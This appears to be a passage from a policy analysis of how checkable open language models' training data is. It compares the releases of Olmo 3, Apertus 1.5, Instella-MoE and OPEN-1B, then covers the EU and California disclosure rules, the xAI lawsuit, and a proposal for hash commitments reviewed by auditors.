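Olmo 3 remains one of the most complete releases. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer model family from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) presents a model that uses 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token. Gensyn trained the fourth model, OPEN-1B, so that others could repeat the training exactly. "Not found" in the table doesn't mean that the developer has withheld the item.

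| Release | Downloadable corpus | Per-file hashes | Batch order | Intermediate checkpoints | Optimiser states | Later training stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Yes, both training mixes and source pools | In Hugging Face's file pointers | Not found | All of them | Not found | Data and checkpoints |
| Apertus 1.5 | Source datasets in listed versions | In Hugging Face's pointers, for sources hosted there | Not found | Major ones | Not found | Data and checkpoints |
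| Instella-MoE | Data mixtures; hosted files not found | Not found | Not found | From each major stage | Not found | Data mixtures and checkpoints |
| OPEN-1B | Yes | Not found | Implied by exact replay | Every 100 steps | Implied by exact replay | Not found |

Ettinger and colleagues also count Stanford's Marin and LLM360's K2-V2 as fully open, but readers can't tell from that label which of the six items each one provides. They also can't assume that models trained on the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text, provide all six.

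With Olmo 3, an outsider can look up a document in the training mix, compare file hashes and test whole sources at any saved checkpoint. Ai2 also offers a 150-billion-token sample of the pretraining data, which is more than enough for dataset inference and much easier to download. The checker still needs a fair set of texts that the model didn't train on. The main obstacle to further checks is that outsiders don't have the batch order. Without it, they can't run the order test that exposed the apparent labelling error in Pythia, or measure whether a segment's text left fresh traces in the next checkpoint. The released mixes contain the actual tokens used in training, and the public code and logs might help someone rebuild the order, but that person would also need to know how the training program divided the tokens into files. Replaying a segment from the middle of the run would also require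 the optimiser states.

Checking Apertus 1.5 has to begin with Apertus 1.0, because Xu and colleagues started from that version's weights, already trained on 15 trillion tokens. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion more and the 70-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion more. They list the version and licence of every dataset, but the Swiss National AI Institute explains in its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) that the developers filtered the large datasets for toxic text, personal information and websites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025. Anyone who downloads the source datasets therefore has text that the models were never trained on, and needs the same filters and opt-out list to remove it. In July 2026 the institute said the text-preparation code for version 1.5 was still to come, and in October Xu and colleagues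 listed data-preparation pipelines among the released items.

The institute also reports using "Goldfish loss", which ignores the prediction error on about one token in 50. An exact replay of training has to skip the same tokens. The method aims to stop the models from reciting passages longer than 50 tokens, so an author who fails to extract a chapter from Apertus learns very little about whether it was in the training data.

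Searching the declared data is more informative. *Apertus* (2025), the report on the first generation, says that its developers released the code for recreating the data, and *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes a searchable index of 8.6 trillion of the data's 15.2 trillion tokens. An author who finds a match knows that the text is in the declared data, but the lack of a match doesn't rule this out, because the index omits 43 per cent of the tokens.

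Instella-MoE's checkpoints let an outsider compare the model before and after each stage. But if there is only one checkpoint per stage, an outsider can't replay part of pretraining without replaying all of it. OPEN-1B is the only model in the table that an outsider can check by repeating a chosen step and comparing hashes, but it is much smaller than the others.

### Weights with only a description of the data

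Most developers of open-weight models publish much less. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin found in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that Google used one document to describe the training data of its "Gemma/Gemini Pro family", although the models differ and only Gemma's weights are public. Among Chinese developers, the lab found a summary only from MiniMax, and none from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, which have released some of the strongest open-weight models.

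An outsider can still look for planted marks in such a model, try to make it recite a passage, or test whether it recognises the published order of a benchmark's examples. These tests can show that a particular text was in the training data, but they can't confirm the developer's description, because many different corpora would fit it. "Filtered text from Common Crawl", for example, could refer to any selection from any of the archive's snapshots.

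Ettinger and colleagues point out that the leading open experiments in reinforcement learning start from models whose pretraining data is secret. If that data included the test questions, rewarding a model at random can raise its score as much as rewarding correct answers. Researchers can't rule out such an overlap without access to the data.

### What the rules require

| Rule | The data | A list | A description | A hash | Who enforces it | Since |
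|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU template | No | Large public datasets and the main crawled domains | Most other sources | No | The European Commission's AI Office | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| California's AB 2013 | No | Sources or owners of datasets | High-level summary | No | The state | January 2026 |
| Open Source AI Definition 1.0 | No | All public data and data available from third parties | All training data | No | No public authority | October 2024 |

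The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, including a free and open-source one, to publish a summary of its training content. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. The developer must name and link to each "large" public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3 per cent of the public data of its type. If a developer used public text datasets totalling 10 trillion tokens, a dataset of up to 300 billion tokens could go unnamed. A developer that crawled text itself must name the crawlers and list the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content, though small companies can list fewer.

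The template leaves out most of what a checker needs. It has no field for a file hash, and the developer doesn't have to disclose individual works or the proportions of the data mix. The developer reports the size of the text data only as one of three ranges. The middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so a model trained on 2 billion tokens would fall in the same range as Olmo 3 7B, which was trained on 5.93 trillion.

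The obligation began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says the office will check whether a developer has completed the form properly, but not whether particular works were in the training data.

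Open Future complained in December 2025, in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released models without a meaningful summary since the rule took effect. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. By 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab, where two of those researchers work, had found 39 and thought about 20 were missing. OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most developers named Common Crawl without giving the version, and none listed the websites they had crawled themselves.

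In late August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries nor taken part in informal talks.

A good summary and a checkable model are different things, as Apertus 1.5 illustrates. The AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gave its summary full marks for describing public datasets but only a C for transparency overall, mainly because the Swiss institute had ticked "yes" for using crawlers without giving details. The lab's scores measure how well a developer has filled in the form, so a company that keeps its whole corpus secret could score higher. The lab also didn't penalise every omission that matters here. Xu and colleagues built Apertus 1.5 by further training Apertus 1.0, but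 the institute entered "N/A" in the field for existing models that the new one modifies, so someone with only the form could easily miss that the starting weights weren't random.

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), it requires developers to post high-level summaries of the training datasets for any generative AI system made available since January 2022. The summaries must cover 12 categories of information, including who owns the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. The same summary could accurately describe many versions of a corpus.

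Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general in December 2025 to block the law. In January 2026, Sokhansanj's *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* noted that the state hadn't yet enforced it. On 5 March a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the judge found only that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win, and didn't decide whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed. CAIDP, an advocacy group that follows the case, wrote in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that it expected a ruling later in 2026.

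The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit known for its definition of open-source software, published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. The definition has no legal force. Its data clause requires enough information for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. A developer doesn't have to distribute the training data, but must describe all of it, including any it can't share, and say where to get the data that is publicly available or for sale. This may be enough for someone who wants to build a similar model, but two models can perform almost identically even if one was trained on 250 poisoned documents.

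### Arguments over how much to publish

Copyright is probably the hardest obstacle to publishing a corpus, because a legal exception that allows a developer to train on a text doesn't necessarily allow it to distribute copies. Apertus reduces the risk by using permissively licensed data and honouring opt-outs, but this excludes much of the text that its competitors use. Even publishing a list of sources can expose a developer to lawsuits. The AI Accountability Lab found that no summary mentioned any of the data sources then at issue in court cases over AI training.

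Privacy is a separate reason for caution. A public corpus makes scattered personal details easy to search, and deleting them later doesn't remove copies that others have already downloaded. Both concerns are much stronger reasons to withhold the text than to withhold the names and versions of datasets, or document hashes that include a secret random value.

The trade-secret argument also applies to lists and descriptions. xAI calls its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public" in its complaint, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). CAIDP replies that xAI is claiming ownership of information about material it took from others. Both have a point. Knowing that a competitor used Wikipedia is worth little, but a developer may need many experiments to find the filters and proportions for its data mix. According to Bloomberg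 Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the judge faulted xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals".

Some items take far more storage than others. At four bytes per number, the optimiser state for a 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 56 gigabytes, so keeping one with each of 1,000 checkpoints would require 56 terabytes, more than twice the size of Olmo 3 7B's tokenised training data. A batch-order file for the same model would take up less than 3 gigabytes and a list of file hashes almost nothing, so storage costs don't justify leaving out either.

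Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* points out that without disclosure, privacy watchdogs can't assess whether developers trained models on sensitive data, and researchers struggle to understand what went into the models. It also reports that open-source developers have been more transparent than the large companies. This suggests that the disclosure paperwork is manageable, although open-source developers also have fewer commercial secrets to protect.

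### Public commitments and private audits

A developer could also publish a hash of its data and show the text only to an auditor. Before training, the developer would compute and timestamp a commitment to the files, settings and batch order. After training, the auditor would recompute the commitment from the private data, run memorisation tests on the checkpoints, replay some segments of the training run and publish the results.

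This avoids most of the objections to publication. The developer doesn't distribute copyrighted text, and a hash-tree root doesn't reveal how it mixed its data. A second auditor could confirm years later that the developer was showing the same data as before. But the public has to trust the auditors' competence and independence, especially if the developer chooses and pays them.

The commitment would also help in copyright disputes. If an author suspects that a developer trained on her book, the developer could reveal the matching document with a short inclusion proof, or prove that the committed corpus contained no identical document. An absence proof wouldn't rule out an edited copy or undeclared data, so the auditor's replays would still matter.

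Neither the EU nor California requires any of this. But the EU template has optional comment fields, and the Commission invites developers to disclose more than the minimum, so a developer could enter a 64-digit root there today. Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026) describes a Commission consultation on stronger duties, open until 3 November 2026. The options include record-keeping, independent audits and a rebuttable presumption that a developer used a protected work, though the Commission says these aren't necessarily its preferred options. Under such a presumption, an early commitment and an independent audit would give a developer much more evidence for its defence than a completed summary alone.
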